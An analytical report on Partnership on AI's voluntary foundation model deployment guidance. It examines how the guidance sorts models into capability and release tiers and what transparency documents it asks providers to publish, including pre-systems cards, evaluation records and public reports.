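# Transparency Reporting Tiers in Partnership on AI's Foundation Model Deployment Guidance

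## What the guidance is and how it was made

In October 2023 Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, civil society groups, universities and media organisations, published *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. It is a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that build large AI models. On PAI's website, a developer selects how capable the model is and how it will reach users, and gets a list of practices to follow. The list is longer for more capable and more widely available models. Several of the practices consist of publishing documents about the model, so the amount of documentation PAI asks for also depends on the model's capability and how it is released.

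Partnership on AI (PAI) sorts its 22 guidelines under four headings: Research & Development (five), Pre-Deployment (six), Post-Deployment (four) and Societal Impact (seven). The Societal Impact guidelines set out duties that apply throughout a model's life rather than in a single phase. Each guideline has "baseline practices", which are PAI's suggested minimum, or "recommended practices", which go further, and most have both.

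### The basic terms

A foundation model is trained on broad data, and others can adapt it or build on it for many uses. PAI's examples include GPT-4, Claude and Llama. Adapting a model can mean fine-tuning it, which is further training on extra data for a particular job, or prompting it with written instructions. The guidance covers the developer's own chat interface, but not the applications that other companies build on the model.

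The guidance is for model providers, the organisations that train foundation models and make them available. PAI places providers in the middle of a chain, after the suppliers of chips, cloud computing and data, and before application developers, the people who use the applications and the people the applications affect. The last two groups are not always the same people. In PAI's example of a medical AI, the doctor is the consumer and the patient is the affected user. PAI gives three reasons for starting with providers: they have an outsized influence on everything built later, they had little regulation or shared practice to follow in 2023, and people across sectors were interested in agreeing on norms for them.

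A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it responds. A model has open weights when its provider lets others download those numbers, run the model on their own machines and change it. Otherwise, users normally reach the model through an API, which sends their requests to the provider's computers and lets the provider monitor use and cut off access. Models with open weights can still differ in how open they are. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) ranks two research models, OLMo and Pythia, as more open than Meta's Llama 3 because they come with more of their components and fewer restrictions.

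PAI names model cards and system cards as formats that providers can follow when they report on a model, but it does not require either. A model card is a short standard document on a model's uses, performance and limits. A system card is a longer report, usually issued at release, on the developer's evaluations of the model, the risks it found and the safeguards it added.

These documents matter because researchers, journalists and business customers can see little of a model from outside and rely mostly on what the developer chooses to disclose. Questioning a chatbot does not reveal what data it was trained on, how much computing power the training took, which dangerous abilities the developer tested for before release, or how often users break the rules. Downloading the weights helps with testing, but the training data and the developer's own test results remain hidden unless the developer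 publishes them.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that transparency among foundation model developers fell in 2025 after rising the year before, and that developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, identifies "critical information deficits" that call for stronger policy. PAI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) raises the concern that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels, where the public cannot read it.

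### Partnership on AI

According to *Regulating Reality* (2025), a study of PAI's work on synthetic media, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded PAI in 2016, and Apple joined in 2017. The same companies supplied its first multi-year grants. PAI has since grown to about 140 partner organisations, according to the list in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and companies are a clear minority of them. The list includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the BBC, UNICEF and the Wikimedia Foundation. Anthropic is not on the list, although one of its employees worked on the guidance.

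Companies provided 53% of PAI's revenue and philanthropy the other 47%, according to the 2025 report, a more even split than in PAI's membership. Each for-profit partner makes an annual contribution.

### From the first meetings to the release

Work on the guidance began in 2022 with meetings of PAI's Safety Critical AI Steering Committee, and formally started with a workshop that PAI and IBM hosted in April 2023. Over the following summer, a working group led by Madhulika Srikumar, PAI's lead for AI safety, developed the text through further workshops and meetings. PAI says more than 40 institutions took part.

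Partnership on AI names 15 members of the working group. Eight were company staff, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and IBM. Five came from research and policy institutes: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The other two worked for Partnership on AI.

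PAI released the guidance at its policy forum in London on 24 October 2023. It timed the release to come shortly before the first international summit on AI safety, which the British government hosted on 1 and 2 November. The White House had already obtained two rounds of voluntary commitments from AI companies. In its press release, Partnership on AI (2023) presented the guidance as a way to inform these policy discussions and called it the first comprehensive guidance for model providers.

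Public comment stayed open until 15 January 2024. In July 2024 PAI published the paper by Srikumar and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub. The paper extends the advice on open models to the firms that adapt, host and build on them. In November 2024 PAI announced three checklists for combinations of capability and release that it thought needed distinct treatment. The announcement came in *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a blog post with advice for EU officials.

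The press release promised an updated version for spring 2024, but it is not clear that one was ever published. The closest thing to an update is the set of checklists. The one for frontier models available through an API, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), has rewritten definitions, and its description of foundation models now includes AI "agents" that carry out tasks across several applications. However, the checklists cover only three situations and leave the others unchanged.

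No later revision seems to exist. The last entry in the *Workstream* list for the project on the Partnership on AI (PAI) website dates from 26 November 2024. PAI's *Resource Library* lists about a year of newer work, up to October 2026, on agents, labour and AI auditing, but no new edition of the guidance. The guidance still appears on PAI's home page, and the 2026 transparency report builds on "our 2023 Guidance". PAI had said it would keep its categories of models and releases current, but the website's examples of chatbots are still Claude, ChatGPT, Bard and Llama.

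### Legal force and checking

The guidance has no legal force. Partnership on AI (PAI) offers it as guidelines for "voluntary action", with no penalty for ignoring them, and states on the website that it is "not intended to replace regulation". PAI describes the guidelines as a "normative baseline", meaning the minimum that responsible developers should do, and not as full instructions for doing it.

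Helping to draft the guidance did not commit anyone to it. PAI states in a disclaimer that readers should not take the text as the view of any individual contributor or organisation. So the presence of an OpenAI or Anthropic employee in the working group is not evidence that either company adopted or follows the guidance.

There also appears to be no way for a company to sign up to the guidance. The only sign-up on its website is for a mailing list. By contrast, PAI's framework on synthetic media (AI-generated images, audio and video) has named organisational supporters, and PAI says 18 of them submitted case studies on how they applied it. In 2023, PAI planned something similar for the foundation model guidance, with a group that would apply it and produce yearly case examples or analysis "via a public reporting process".

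PAI has since reviewed organisations' practices from the outside. For the 2026 edition, it read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how far 13 organisations were documenting the impacts of their models. This review is useful and the nearest thing to a check, but it covers four information-sharing practices rather than all 22 guidelines, and it depends on what the organisations had already made public.

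There is little evidence that others use the guidance. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in its catalogue of AI tools, but does not vet or endorse the tools it lists. The entry shows no use cases, which is only weak evidence that the guidance goes unused, because use cases appear only if users volunteer their experience. Without recorded use cases, anyone who wants to know whether a developer follows the guidance has to compare the developer's documents with the text.

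### The objection that companies wrote their own standard

More than half of the named working group came from companies that train AI models, the organisations the guidance is meant to hold to a standard. These companies have an interest in a minimum that is easy to meet or that they already meet. They also fund a good part of PAI's work.

People had raised this worry about PAI before the guidance existed. The digital rights organisation Access Now resigned from PAI on 13 October 2020, after about a year as a member. In its letter, it described "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and wrote that it had not found that PAI had changed member companies' attitudes. Access Now also wanted human rights impact assessments and outright bans on some technologies, such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, and thought that stakeholders with such different views could not produce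 anything close to that.

The letter is three years older than the guidance and concerns PAI as a whole, so it cannot establish how the guidance was made. Its complaint about substance partly applies to the guidance. Although one of the 22 guidelines asks for human rights due diligence, none is an outright ban, and providers decide under their own policies when a model should not be released.

The paper *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that participants in processes like these are generally self-selected, which gives their conclusions only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. This criticism applies to the nonprofits as much as to the companies. The paper mentions PAI as an example of a multistakeholder body, though in connection with earlier non-binding agreements on generative AI rather than this guidance.

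PAI answers first by pointing to its rules. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page, its main corporate funding is general support that companies cannot tie to a particular programme. Its bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit representatives on the board, and directors do not decide the substance of individual projects. In practice, the separation between directors and projects is looser than this suggests. Jerremy Holland of Apple chaired PAI's board when the guidance came out and was also one of the 15 members of the working group. This need not break the rule, since a member can contribute to a draft without deciding what goes in it.

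Industry and nonprofit organisations wrote the guidance together, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called this origin as distinctive as the content. Markus Anderljung of GovAI thought the guidance could speed up the spread of good practice and set a baseline. Partnership on AI quotes eight supporters in its press release. All of them had a role on its board, its steering committee or the working group, so they knew the process well but were not independent of it.

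The most substantial of these statements came from Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who sat on the steering committee. She wrote that updated regulation was urgently needed, and she did not offer the guidance as a substitute for it. She argued that written best practices are useful at the stage when a foundation model may not yet be tied to any use that would clearly trigger regulation. There was also a practical reason to involve companies, because much of what counted as good practice in 2023 existed only inside them, and PAI wanted providers to share it.

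These replies deal well with the charge that industry wrote the guidance alone. They deal less well with the narrower charge that company staff kept the minimum low, because a list of members cannot show whose view prevailed on a particular line. The guidance's wording is better evidence, but it is mixed. For frontier models behind an API, Partnership on AI puts publication of a "key ingredient list", with facts such as computing power and training data approach, in the baseline, not the optional extras. But the baseline only lists what such a document "can include", and it excuses the provider where publishing "carries sufficient risk of harm", without naming anyone other than the provider to judge when it does.

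## How a model is placed in a tier

A provider classifies its own model by answering three questions on PAI's website. The provider picks one of three model types and one of four release types, and the combination is the model's tier. The third question is whether the release is a significant update to an existing model. If it is, PAI encourages the provider to review the guidelines again. PAI said in its press release that the AI community had previously lacked consensus on how to define these categories.

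### Choosing a model type

For each model type, Partnership on AI (PAI) gives a description, a few questions and some examples. The table shortens the questions. One yes is enough to place a model in that type, because PAI asks whether "any" of the questions apply.

| Model type | Questions | PAI's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialized | Does the model serve a narrow, well-defined domain or task? Are its capabilities less useful in other contexts? Is the risk of misuse lower across contexts? | Music generation models |
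| Advanced | Can it generate text, audio or video that people find hard to tell from reality? Could misuse of it help with impersonation, disinformation, or chemical, biological or cyber attacks? Is it useful across many contexts? Does it involve several modalities, such as text and images? | Text-to-speech, voice impersonation, image and video generators, code generation (GitHub Copilot), scientific models, multimodal models (GPT-4), chatbots |
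| Frontier | Does it enable significantly more advanced capabilities than the current state of the art? Does it use parameters or computing power that greatly exceed current standards? Does it show self-learning beyond that of current AI? Does the provider let it execute commands or act directly in the real world? | "Extremely large multimodal models" |

Many models match more than one type. PAI tells providers to choose the matching type with the higher capability, so a provider should start with the frontier questions and work down. Even a model with a narrow purpose is specialized only if none of the advanced or frontier questions applies.

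The advanced type is broad enough to include both general chatbots and single-purpose tools for imitating voices, since a narrow tool can also do serious harm. Partnership on AI's November 2024 checklist for open models of this type distinguishes narrow-purpose from general-purpose models but is the same for both.

### Choosing a release type

Open access means the provider releases at least the weights, free or under a commercial licence, and may also release the code, training data and architecture. Under restricted API and hosted access, people use the model through an API, a cloud platform or the provider's own interface, without getting a copy of it. Under closed development, only the provider's staff and a few outside testers can use the model.

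A research release shares knowledge for others to build on, for example through a demonstration or a fine-tuned version of an existing model. A release qualifies if it meets any one of three criteria: it showcases research artifacts, needs significant further work before commercial use, or has less functionality and robustness than commercial equivalents. PAI excludes small individual projects.

The provider chooses the way it first intends to release the model. If it releases in phases, it picks the current phase and returns to the guidance as its plans progress. A frontier model in internal testing therefore starts with 8 guidelines and moves to all 22 when the provider opens an API.

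PAI gives no rule for choosing between release types when a model could fit more than one. Suppose a laboratory publishes the weights of an advanced model to demonstrate a new training method. It could classify this as open access, which has 19 guidelines, or as a research release, which has 10. PAI describes research releases as "restricted", which suggests that weights anyone can download belong under open access, but none of its three questions about research releases mentions a restriction.

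The distinction between closed and restricted access has also changed. In 2023, closed development meant that the public had no access to the model. In its November 2024 blog post, Partnership on AI used the category for models that companies integrate directly into products "without public release", which it compared to recommender systems. A frontier model inside a company's own product could now count as closed, which carries 8 guidelines, or as "hosted through a proprietary interface", which carries 22. The choice affects transparency because the shorter list has no guideline on public reporting.

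### Significant updates

An update is significant if it drastically enhances the model's architecture, knowledge, modalities or capabilities, poses new risks that need evaluation, or meaningfully expands the model's beneficial and harmful applications. PAI's examples are adding video to a text-only model and connecting a model to live databases. After a significant update, the provider should revisit the guidelines for its tier "as appropriate". A provider that fills in the form again also chooses a model type again, so an update can move a model from advanced to frontier.

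OpenAI, for example, documented its GPT-5.1 update in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. The addendum gives updated safety results for the two versions of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had also expanded its standard evaluations to cover mental health and users' emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

PAI's rule works less well for gradual change, because several small updates could alter a model considerably without any one of them being drastic. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies adjust models and the software around them and as users change their behaviour. It recommends reviews after major changes together with continuous automated monitoring. PAI's update rule covers only the reviews, although PAI's separate guideline on monitoring released models fills part of the gap.

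### The twelve tiers

PAI states that all 22 guidelines apply to frontier models with restricted access. The other figures in this table come from counting the guideline headings on PAI's web page.

| Model type | Open access | Restricted API and hosted access | Closed development | Research release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialized | 10 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 5 | 10 |
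| Frontier | None (advice against initial open release) | 22 | 8 | 13 |

In its October 2023 summary, Partnership on AI says that the guidelines are "more extensive for more capable models and more available release types". The number of guidelines does mostly increase with capability, for example from 11 to 19 to 22 under restricted access. The exception is closed development, where specialized and advanced models both have five guidelines. The advanced list is still stricter, because scanning for new risks and checking security are baseline practices for an advanced model but only recommended for a specialized one.

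The number of guidelines does not always increase with availability. Closed development has the shortest list for every model type, and research releases have the next shortest. But open access, the most available release type, never has more guidelines than restricted access. For advanced models, the two lists have the same 19 headings, although some of the practices under them differ. For specialized models, the open access list is one guideline shorter because it omits third-party inspection of models and training data. PAI does not give a reason for this omission. It may have thought that outsiders can inspect downloaded weights themselves, but they cannot inspect the training data that way.

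The number of headings is also a crude measure of how much PAI asks for. Third-party inspection is a baseline practice for a specialized model behind an API, only a recommendation for an advanced one, and a baseline practice again for a frontier one. Risk does not obviously explain this pattern, which may be a drafting slip.

The website's list for closed frontier models contains a clearer error. Under the heading on security vulnerabilities, it has the text for a different guideline, the pre-systems card, which sets out plans for training, testing and risk management before development starts. The 2024 checklist for the same tier has the security text under that heading and no pre-systems card. Both versions list 8 guidelines, but a provider that keeps a frontier model in-house would find guidance to write a pre-systems card only on the website.

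### Four worked examples

Music generation is PAI's only example of a specialized model, but it may no longer fit that type. A specialized model with restricted access, such as a music generator behind an API, has 11 guidelines. However, one of the questions used to identify advanced models is whether people find the model's audio hard to distinguish from reality, "even if narrow purpose". If the generator's songs pass for human recordings, or it can imitate a real singer, the rule about choosing the higher type makes it an advanced model, with 19 guidelines.

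In 2023, PAI listed GPT-4 by name as an advanced model, the middle type. Because OpenAI kept the weights and offered the model through ChatGPT and an API, GPT-4 fell in a tier with 19 guidelines. It was among the most capable models available when the guidance came out, and PAI named no existing product as an example of a frontier model, so the frontier type seems to have been for models that did not exist yet.

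A biology model that only predicts how mutations change a virus has as narrow a purpose as the music generator, and it may be quite small. But someone could misuse it to help prepare a biological attack, so it is classed as advanced. PAI gives it 19 guidelines whether the provider publishes the weights or offers an API, compared with 10 or 11 for a specialized model. It is less clear whether such a model could ever be classed as frontier, because PAI mentions only general-purpose models when describing the frontier type, but its first frontier question covers any significant advance in capability.

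The last example is a 2026 agent that uses tools to carry out a user's requests, such as booking a trip or fixing a program. It sends the messages, runs the commands and makes the payments. Its provider lets it act "directly in the real world", so the answer to one frontier question is yes, even if several companies sell equally capable agents. If the provider offers the model through an API, all 22 guidelines apply. The answer could change if another company supplies the tools, because the question is about what the model provider enables, and the guidance does not cover applications that other companies build.

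### Problems with the frontier definition

PAI's questions about capability and scale define a frontier model by comparison with other models of the time, so a model that only equals the best one available does not qualify as frontier. Suppose one company releases a frontier model in January and a competitor matches it in June. The competitor's model counts as advanced, although both models can do the same things and have similar potential for misuse. The January model may also lose its frontier status if its provider reclassifies it at the next update.

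Other definitions are looser. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) explains that companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit treated as frontier those general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Brundage and colleagues include general-purpose systems that are at most a year behind the best current performance. They also cite the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The competitor's June model would normally count as frontier under all three definitions.

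If a model behind an API loses frontier status, only three guidelines no longer apply to its provider: developing and releasing the model in careful stages, writing a pre-systems card, and disclosing severe risks to the labour market. The difference is much larger for open weights. PAI advises against initial open release of a frontier model because it considers the capabilities new and insufficiently tested, but it gives a list of 19 guidelines for openly releasing an advanced one. The advice against open release therefore doesn't apply to a company that publishes weights slightly behind the state of the art, unless the model counts as frontier under one of the other questions.

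Still, a good argument for a relative definition is that it keeps the group small as the field advances. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models different training compute thresholds would cover. The fixed threshold in the EU's AI Act would cover between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. A threshold relative to the largest training run so far would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. PAI's definition is based on more than compute, but the same logic applies.

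The question about real-world actions has the opposite problem, because it contains no comparison with other models and so covers more of them as agents become common. GitHub Copilot, which PAI lists as an advanced model, now has an agent mode, and GitHub (2025) announced OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its new default model. An ordinary coding agent that runs commands on a programmer's computer fits PAI's wording, though few people would call it paradigm-shifting. If its provider publishes the weights, the advice against open release also applies to it.

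It makes sense to be stricter with agents because they can do damage before a person checks their work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a later proposal for sorting AI systems, also puts any system that a developer offers for autonomous operation in at least its Tier 3. But autonomy and a breakthrough in capability are different grounds for concern, and PAI uses the frontier label for both. The label can therefore apply to an agent with modest capabilities but not to a model as capable as the best in the world.

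Partnership on AI changed the test in its 2024 checklist for frontier models behind an API. A model "could be considered" frontier if it meets "at least some" of the criteria, and the criterion on real-world actions now mentions "agentic AI". This may mean that acting through tools is no longer enough by itself to make a model frontier, but "some" is vague, and the website still uses "any". The checklist also dates from before agents became ordinary products.

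### Classification without numbers

Providers classify their own models, and PAI sets no numerical threshold for what counts as "significantly more advanced" or for how much computing power would "greatly exceed current standards". It also does not ask providers to publish the tier they chose or their reasons. A company could therefore choose a tier with a shorter list of guidelines, and outsiders might never find out.

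OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it "is not a frontier model", according to AllSides (2025). McKay reports in *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* that when the model came to ChatGPT, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said it added no new modalities or ways of interacting and did not surpass o3, another OpenAI model, in intelligence. OpenAI was using its own idea of a frontier model, and no outside body had to agree, though its reasons are similar to PAI's questions about capability and significant updates.

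PAI's tiers would have limited the effect of this decision. Public reporting is a baseline practice for both frontier models and advanced models behind an API, so a provider that follows the guidance cannot skip it by calling a frontier model advanced. Self-classification does more harm at other boundaries, such as those between specialized and advanced models or between closed and restricted access.

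Partnership on AI explains its decision not to use a simple cut-off by saying that it "avoids oversimplification by not solely equating model size or generality with risk". A threshold based on size could miss the virus model, for example. Size is also an unreliable guide to capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data, optimisation and new architectures can make a model more capable without more compute. Brundage and colleagues add that the compute used in initial training has become less informative, because companies now get more of their gains from reinforcement learning, a later kind of training, and from giving models more computing power when they answer.

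This is a convincing argument against using size alone, but it does not explain why PAI has no measurable test. The 12-month definitions put a number on capability without using size. Brundage and colleagues accept that their definition misses systems that are dangerous in one area but weak in general. They suggest setting one threshold for general capability and others for specific risks, with meeting any one of them being enough. They also note that regulators often prefer imperfect measures such as compute because these are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

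PAI's format would suit several thresholds, since one "yes" answer is already enough to place a model in a type. PAI could attach a benchmark or a date to some questions and leave the rest to judgement, though someone would still need to check the numbers. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a developer's declared purpose can raise a system's tier but never lower it below what its capability or autonomy indicates. PAI similarly tells providers to choose the higher type, but leaves them to apply the rule themselves.

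## What developers are asked to publish before release

PAI asks for up to six documents before a model reaches users. They range from a plan that the provider writes before development starts to guidance for companies that build on the finished model. Only the public report is clearly for everyone. The others go to regulators, outside experts or other developers, or stay with the provider. If a document stays with the provider, the provider includes its main lessons in the public report.

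The table follows the lists on Partnership on AI's website. It leaves out open frontier models, which have no list.

| Document | Contents | Audience | Baseline | Recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-systems card | Quality management plans, intended approach to training data, planned tests and safety evaluations, responsible AI practices, development team | Regulators "where required"; possibly outside experts | Frontier: restricted, closed (website only) | Safety case and expert review, in the same tiers |
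| Record of internal evaluations | Methods, results, limitations, steps to fix problems | The provider; the public gets the insights | All tiers except specialized closed and advanced closed | None |
| Record of external evaluations | The same, for tests by outside researchers | The provider; the public gets the insights | Advanced: open, restricted. Frontier: restricted, research | None |
| Red-team findings | Misuses, harms and failures that testers found by attacking the model | The public, with some discretion for the provider | Advanced: open, restricted. Frontier: restricted | None |
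| Public report with key ingredient list | How the provider made the model, its performance, uses, risks and limits, and test results | The public | All open, restricted and research tiers | Use of standard formats, such as model cards |
| Downstream use documentation | Suitable uses, limits, ways to reduce risk, safe development practices | Developers who build on the model | Advanced: open, restricted. Frontier: restricted, research | Specialized: open, restricted, research. Advanced: research |

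The record of internal evaluations is the most common of these documents, appearing in nine of the eleven tiers that have a list. The public report is next, with eight. For research releases of specialized and advanced models, PAI asks for the internal evaluation record and the key ingredient list only "as appropriate".

Partnership on AI's 2024 checklist for advanced open models uses different headings, none of which is for a public report before release. The checklist keeps the guidance for downstream developers and says providers should "consider" disclosing their data sources. The website still has the older list, so providers of these models have two versions to choose from.

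### The pre-systems card

A pre-systems card describes how a provider intends to build and test a frontier model. The provider writes it "before research begins" and updates it as the work goes on. Readers could compare it with the later system card to check whether the provider ran the tests it had planned.

This check only works if someone outside the company sees the card, and PAI does little to ensure that. The guideline's one-line description begins with "disclose", but none of the practices under it includes publishing the card. Under the baseline, the provider submits the card to regulators for review "where required", so in a country without such a requirement, a provider could meet the baseline with a card that no outsider reads. Showing it to independent experts is only a recommended practice. PAI notes that baseline practices for this kind of disclosure "are still emerging".

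PAI also recommends a written "safety case", which explains "why the model is safe enough to develop". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares safety cases for AI training with those that companies need to build and operate nuclear power plants. The evidence is harder to get for an AI model that does not exist yet. The developer can test smaller versions, forecast the full model's capabilities, and explain how it will protect the weights and when it would stop training, but it cannot test the model itself. Even so, a safety case commits the company to the conclusion that going ahead is safe. A company could complete the basic card, which only describes plans, without ever stating this.

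PAI does not explain where it got the idea, but the name adapts the system card, already a familiar format. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, lists model cards and system cards alongside crisis hotlines and incident sharing as ways to build trust. PAI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, a statement from earlier in 2023 about the "Shared Protocols" that became the guidance, promises advice on how to disclose and reduce risks but does not mention a pre-development document.

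Similar ideas were certainly in circulation. Three days after PAI released its guidance, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described information that companies could give governments before training. It was a menu of practices that companies were already using or that researchers and civil society groups were considering, so it and PAI's card may have come out of the same discussions. The British list is more specific than PAI's. It includes:

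- the most computing power the company plans to use, and where that computing power is
- evidence from smaller models that the full training run is not too risky
- the dangerous capabilities the company expects the model to have
- an overall assessment of why the run is safe enough to go ahead

The last item is similar to PAI's safety case. The British document lists it with everything else a company could send to the government, but PAI makes it an optional extra.

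Belfield (2025) explains in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* what outsiders could do with these details. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. If a company states its planned compute, the size of its dataset, the length of the training run and the capability it expects, a government can check whether the four are consistent and ask questions if they are not. Advance notice also gives outside testers time to prepare. If the company names its testers and says how long they will have, anyone can later check whether those testers were given that time.

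PAI's card would help with the last of these, since it covers planned evaluations, but it is not much use for the consistency check because it has no line for compute, training dates or expected capability. In a separate guideline on developing and releasing models in careful stages, PAI asks frontier providers to forecast a model's capabilities before development. The forecast is for the company's own risk assessment, though, and sharing documentation of this work with government bodies "as required" is only a recommended practice.

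Some later proposals go much further. In *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for licensing frontier AI, a company that wants to train a large model submits an application with the model's full architecture, training data, planned deployment and exact amount of computation. An agency then decides "solely on the basis of this document" whether the company may train it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would at first only require notifying the government, and might later require a risk assessment or approval, as with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Anthropic's proposed transparency rules, by contrast, would require a system card for each model "at the time of deployment". Before that, the public would see the company's standing framework for developing and evaluating its models.

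*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gathered experts' views on a related measure, the registration of large training runs in advance. Several thought it could help governments prepare and prevent surprises. Others doubted that it would reduce risk unless someone had the power to intervene. Individual experts worried about compliance costs, the difficulty of predicting a model's abilities from a description of its training, and companies racing each other if the information became public. PAI largely avoids the racing problem by not making the card public. The doubt about enforcement applies fully to the card, because PAI's guidance gives even a regulator that receives one no power to act on it.

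The stronger criticism of PAI's card is that it covers too little information and doesn't ensure that anyone outside the company reads it. The objection that it creates too much work is weaker because, as Belfield points out, a company planning an expensive training run already has most of this information, so writing it down adds little work.

### Evaluation records and red-team findings

Internal evaluations are the provider's own tests of a model before release. They cover problems such as unfairness, harmful outputs and unintended uses, and PAI adds "novel risks" for frontier models. The provider should record its methods and results, the tests' limitations and what it did about any problems.

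PAI does not ask the provider to publish this record, only to "integrate insights" from it in the public report, which leaves the provider to decide what counts as an insight. A separate request on testing is more demanding. PAI asks that the public report include the methods, criteria, results, limitations and gaps of "any internal and external evaluations conducted prior to release". A provider that follows both requests would publish much of what is in the record.

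External evaluations, in which outside researchers test the model, start with advanced models. For frontier models, PAI adds that the researchers should have enough access, computing power and time to test the model properly before release. Otherwise, the published documents can contain a reassuring result that means very little. PAI does not specifically ask the provider to publish how much access and time the researchers had, although this would fit under "limitations". The British government's list explicitly suggests publishing the time and resources spent, the evaluators' expertise and independence, and the access they had.

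PAI asks providers of advanced and frontier models to "responsibly disclose findings" from red-teaming, in line with its advice on public reporting. In red-teaming, testers deliberately attack a model to find ways of misusing it or making it fail. In computer security, responsible disclosure usually means telling a product's maker about a flaw and giving it time to fix the problem before publishing. Here the maker itself is disclosing, so the phrase gives little idea of how long the company may wait or how much it should reveal.

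PAI makes choosing independent red-teamers with an incentive to find flaws a baseline practice for frontier models, but only a recommended one for advanced models. Its list for frontier research releases has no guideline on red-teaming, although it mentions the method as a way to look for new risks. So PAI asks the provider of an ordinary chatbot to share its red-team findings, but does not separately ask this of a laboratory that demonstrates a frontier model to other researchers.

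### The public report

PAI calls this guideline "Publicly report model impacts and 'key ingredient list'". The key ingredient list covers how the provider made the model, and the rest of the report covers what the model can do, its risks and how the provider tested it.

For specialized and advanced models, PAI says the key ingredient list can include compute (the amount of computation used in training), parameters (the model's weights, whose number is a rough measure of its size), architecture (the model's overall design), training data approach, and dataset and model documentation. The provider should also disclose the model's training methodology, performance benchmarks, intended uses, risks, limitations, steps to reduce harm, and details of its evaluations.

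The text for frontier models is different in several ways. The key ingredient list no longer mentions dataset documentation, and training methodology is gone from the other details. The provider may withhold ingredients if sharing them "carries sufficient risk of harm". But PAI asks for some things that it does not ask for in reports on less capable models:

- uses that the provider did not intend but can foresee
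- lessons from developing and releasing the model in stages
- environmental impacts
- impacts on labour, if the model is behind an API

Some of these additions overlap with other parts of the guidance. Providers of advanced models should already report environmental impacts under a separate guideline, so for frontier models PAI has mostly moved the same information into the public report. Providers of all models should test for foreseeable unintended uses, but PAI specifically asks only frontier model providers to publish what those uses are. The labour impacts are a real addition and depend on a guideline that exists only for frontier models with restricted access, under which the provider should set a threshold for severe risks to the labour market and share its findings.

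PAI's frontier guidance therefore offers a different kind of transparency, in which the public may learn more about what a model could do to people and less about how the company made it. This probably suits people worried about misuse or job losses, but it fails those who want to know whether the training data contained private information, copyrighted books or a skewed picture of some group. Dataset documentation is the most useful part of the report for answering those questions, and the baseline for the most capable models omits it.

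The omission may not have been deliberate. Partnership on AI recommends datasheets, a standard way of documenting datasets, as one of the formats for frontier models. The key ingredient list also still includes "training data approach", which a generous provider could read to include a good deal about the data.

These differences are also easy to overstate, because none of the versions has fixed fields. PAI sets out which subjects a report should cover but doesn't say how much detail is enough. It says the key ingredient list "can include" certain items, and in the other lines it asks for "details such as" benchmarks and risks. A provider could leave out an advanced model's parameter count and still claim to follow the text.

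For frontier models only, PAI also recommends "an incremental approach to transparency disclosures", starting with the information that users rely on to assess capabilities and risks and adding more as people gain experience. This is somewhat sensible, since in 2023 nobody had much practice writing such reports, and a short report that people read may be better than a long one they ignore. But PAI gives no timetable and does not say what the full disclosure would eventually contain. It is also odd to list this as a recommended practice, because a provider could use it to justify publishing less at first.

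### The harm exception

The exception for "sufficient risk of harm" appears twice in the frontier text, for models behind an API and for research releases. It covers the key ingredient list and the record of external evaluations, but not the record of internal evaluations or the public report's entries on risks, limitations and test results. Under a literal reading, a provider may keep the number of parameters secret but should still disclose if its own staff found the model unsafe in some respect.

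The text is harder to follow on external evaluations. PAI lets the provider leave outside researchers' findings out of the insights it reports "where sharing findings carries sufficient risk of harm", but a little further down it asks for the results of external evaluations again without this exception. PAI may have written the exception for evaluations and reused it for the ingredients, since "findings" describes test results better than facts like the amount of compute.

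The British government's document argues for withholding information on security grounds, because details of how a company built a model can help others build a similar one, and explanations of how to elicit a dangerous capability can help people who want to use it. A company could publish a summary of its results on dangerous capabilities without explaining how it elicited them. This is a good argument, and probably few people would want a company to publish working instructions for getting biological weapons advice out of its model.

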